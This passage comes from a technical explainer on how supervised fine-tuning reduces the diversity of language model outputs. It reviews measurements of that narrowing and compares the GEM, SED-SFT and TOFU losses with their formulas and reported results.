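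Karouzos and colleagues put the share of genuine narrowing at 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for three mathematics tasks, and, among the programming tests, 38 per cent for MBPP and under 10 per cent for HumanEval. These percentages are rough. The averages in the table imply more than 60 per cent for MBPP, and the paper gives the base model's success rate on HumanEval as both 1.6 per cent and 18 per cent. The comparison also needs at least two correct answers per prompt, which skews the base model's figures towards problems that are easy for it.

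The narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one, as developers often do. On GSM8K, this added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Sixteen nearly identical answers provide little more information than one, though Think also had less room to improve because its accuracy was already 93 per cent.

### Narrow teachers

Karouzos and colleagues trace Think's early collapse to its two teachers. If both teachers usually answer a question the same way, even millions of training examples can contain very few kinds of answer, and a model that copies them faithfully will produce just as few. By contrast, SFT on survey answers from enough people brought variety to the human level.

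An equal mixture of two teachers' answers has an entropy of at most the average of their entropies plus $\log 2$, so mixing can at most double the effective number of answers. If each teacher's answers to a question have an effective number of 1.5, the mixture's effective number is at most 3, and it reaches 3 only if the teachers never give the same answer.

The account is plausible but untested. The Think and Instruct data differ in content and format as well as source, and the two SFT stages started from different models. A direct test would vary only the number of teachers.

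Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing by making the Think models answer directly. They report that diversity didn't recover and accuracy fell by up to 32 points. The diversity finding holds for most tasks but not for summarisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, the finished model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose sharply on both sets of news articles. The summaries became much worse, so this isn't a useful way to restore diversity, but the loss isn't entirely fixed in the model's parameters.

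### Which perspective disappeared

On PRISM's questions about contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity. This doesn't show that minority opinions were lost, because Karouzos and colleagues measured only distributional diversity, the spread of a model's outputs. They distinguish this from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives.

A model could phrase one opinion in sixteen unrelated ways and score well. But "the voting age should be 16" and "the voting age should not be 16" are on the same topic and share nearly all their words, so a model that gave each answer half the time might score badly.

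Karouzos and colleagues also scored the answers with a classifier that judges whether two answers contradict each other. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers still conflicted with one another despite their similarity. But the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different points of view or inconsistency. Finding out whose opinion is missing requires a list of opinions and the share of people who hold each, as in the survey experiments.

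### GEM: a weaker push on unlikely tokens

If better data aren't available, a developer can change the SFT loss. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the PopAlign or *ECHO* teams) criticize the usual loss because each training example lowers the probability of every alternative. Training on "I like coffee" makes "I like tea" less likely, even though "tea" is also acceptable.

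Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), uses a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of token $k$ at some position in the text, the copy is

$$\tilde\pi_k=\frac{\pi_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j\pi_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature between 0 and 1. With $y$ for the correct token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}}=-\log\pi_y+\sum_k\tilde\pi_k\log\pi_k,$$

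and training treats $\tilde\pi$ as fixed when it computes the gradient. The push on a token's logit is then its share of the data minus $\tilde\pi_k$, where ordinary SFT would subtract $\pi_k$. Sharpening makes small probabilities smaller, so unlikely tokens get a weaker downward push. At the $\tau$ of 0.7 that Li and colleagues used, a token with a probability of 0.1 per cent, next to one token that has all the rest, gets about a nineteenth of the usual push.

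If every answer has some probability in the data, GEM's optimum is provably proportional to $p^{\tau}$, where $p$ is the data distribution. Reverse KL with an entropy bonus has the same optimum. GEM therefore flattens the data's proportions, so an 80/20 split becomes 73/27.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a general dataset of chat answers. The entropy of the model's predictions was 0.42 with ordinary SFT and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, GEM raised the chance that at least one of 100 programs worked from 75.5 to 82.5 per cent, while the success rate of a single program stayed at about 33 per cent. GEM also reduced the average drop in scores on six tests of earlier abilities from 1.5 points to 0.3.

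With full training, raising the temperature after ordinary SFT would give the same distribution as GEM. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM has the same gradient as the loss $-\tau\log\tilde\pi_y$, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the sharpened copy. Li and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, but a fully trained SFT model would need a temperature of 0.86 to match GEM at 0.6. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops well before the optimum, so the resulting models can differ.

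### SED-SFT: protecting only the open choices

Some tokens should be predictable, such as the digits in the answer to a sum. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore encourage variety only where the model is undecided. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the loss at one position is

$$-\log p+M\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The switch $M$ is 1 if the combined probability of the model's two most likely tokens is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the best-performing version, $M$ is 1 at about 30 per cent of positions.

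The extra term pulls $p$ towards one half, but the ordinary SFT term is stronger. Differentiating the sum shows that the push on any other token $k$ is

$$-\pi_k(1-p)(1+2p).$$

At $p=0.9$ this is 28 per cent of the usual SFT push. The push is still downwards until $p$ reaches 1, so an alternative that never appears in the data still loses probability, but more slowly. Once the model is confident enough, the position no longer qualifies and ordinary SFT resumes.

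The switch does not protect minorities when a choice comes down to two tokens, such as "he" or "she". The two tokens have nearly all the probability between them, so the position counts as predictable even when they are equally likely.

The method is meant to prepare models for reinforcement learning. Immediately after SFT, its average scores on eight mathematics tests were slightly lower than those of ordinary SFT. After reinforcement learning, they were higher: 37.7 versus 35.7 for a Llama model, and 57.2 versus 56.0 for a Qwen model. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the phrasing of answers overlaps, fell from 43.1 to 35.6, so the wording became more varied.

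The gain for Llama depends heavily on the settings. It shrank from 2.1 points to less than 0.1 when 50 or 80 per cent of positions were unprotected instead of 70. GEM did worse than ordinary SFT in both models after reinforcement learning, so its advantages in chat and programming may not carry over to mathematics.

### TOFU: more weight on badly predicted examples

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two processes for lost variety: the model forgets what it knew before, and it neglects rare patterns in the new data. These match two of the situations set out at the start, the absent mode and the rare one. Their tempered focal loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight that depends on how well the model already predicts the correct token:

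$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}}=-g(\pi_y)\,\tau\log\tilde\pi_y,\qquad g(p)=(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

Training treats the weight $g$ as fixed when it computes the gradient, and $\gamma$ controls how steeply the weight falls as the correct token's probability rises. With the chosen setting of $\gamma=3$, the weight is 1.29 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.004 when it is 0.9. Rare patterns therefore keep their influence, while familiar examples barely change the model and so take little more probability from the alternatives.

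Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the losses on six models. On short everyday prompts, Self-BLEU for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers was 44.5 after SFT, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with TOFU. An AI judge rated their quality 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 out of 5, respectively. TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning.

With the extra variety, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 88.0 per cent of GSM8K mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 81.7 per cent, but its average success rate fell from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent.

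### What the new losses do to a mode's share

More variety isn't the same as the right proportions. The table gives calculated results for the simplest case, a choice between two tokens with separate logits, where one token stands for the minority mode. It uses $\tau=0.7$ for GEM and $\tau=0.8$, $\gamma=3$ for TOFU, the settings from their main experiments:

| | SFT | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
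| Final share of a mode with 20% of the data | 20% | 27% | 41% |
| Final share of a mode with 1% of the data | 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| Final share of a mode absent from the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time for an absent mode to fall from 20% to 1% | 49 | 247 | about 9 million |

Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. SED-SFT would give the same results as SFT, because its penalty doesn't apply to a two-way choice.

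GEM and TOFU both raise the probability of a rare mode, and TOFU can raise it far too much. If 1 per cent of weddings take place in the snow, a model that describes snow at 23 per cent of them is more varied but less accurate. Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge that their loss has no well-defined statistical target. In practice, training would stop long before reaching these optima, so the distortion should be smaller.

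GEM and TOFU delay the loss of a mode that is absent from the new data, but they don't prevent it. TOFU practically stops removing the mode once the model predicts the new data well, which is why its figure in the table is nine million. Real networks share parameters between tokens and use optimisers that rescale each step, so the actual delays would differ. But how much of the mode remains still depends on where the model started and when training ended. Slowing the loss is useful if the mode's original share was right, but it preserves part of the bias if the original model was biased, as SDXL was about doctors.

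Adding an entropy bonus to the SFT loss would keep an absent mode's probability above zero even after full training, but this doesn't help much. Setting the gradient to zero shows that every token absent from the data gets the same probability, whether it is a sensible alternative or gibberish. Li and colleagues saw this effect when a model trained this way inserted fragments of unrelated words into an answer about Atlantis.

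Savoury recipe cards contain no information about how often an assistant should suggest dessert, so no choice of loss function can recover that share from them. The restaurant has to supply it, through replay or an explicit target.
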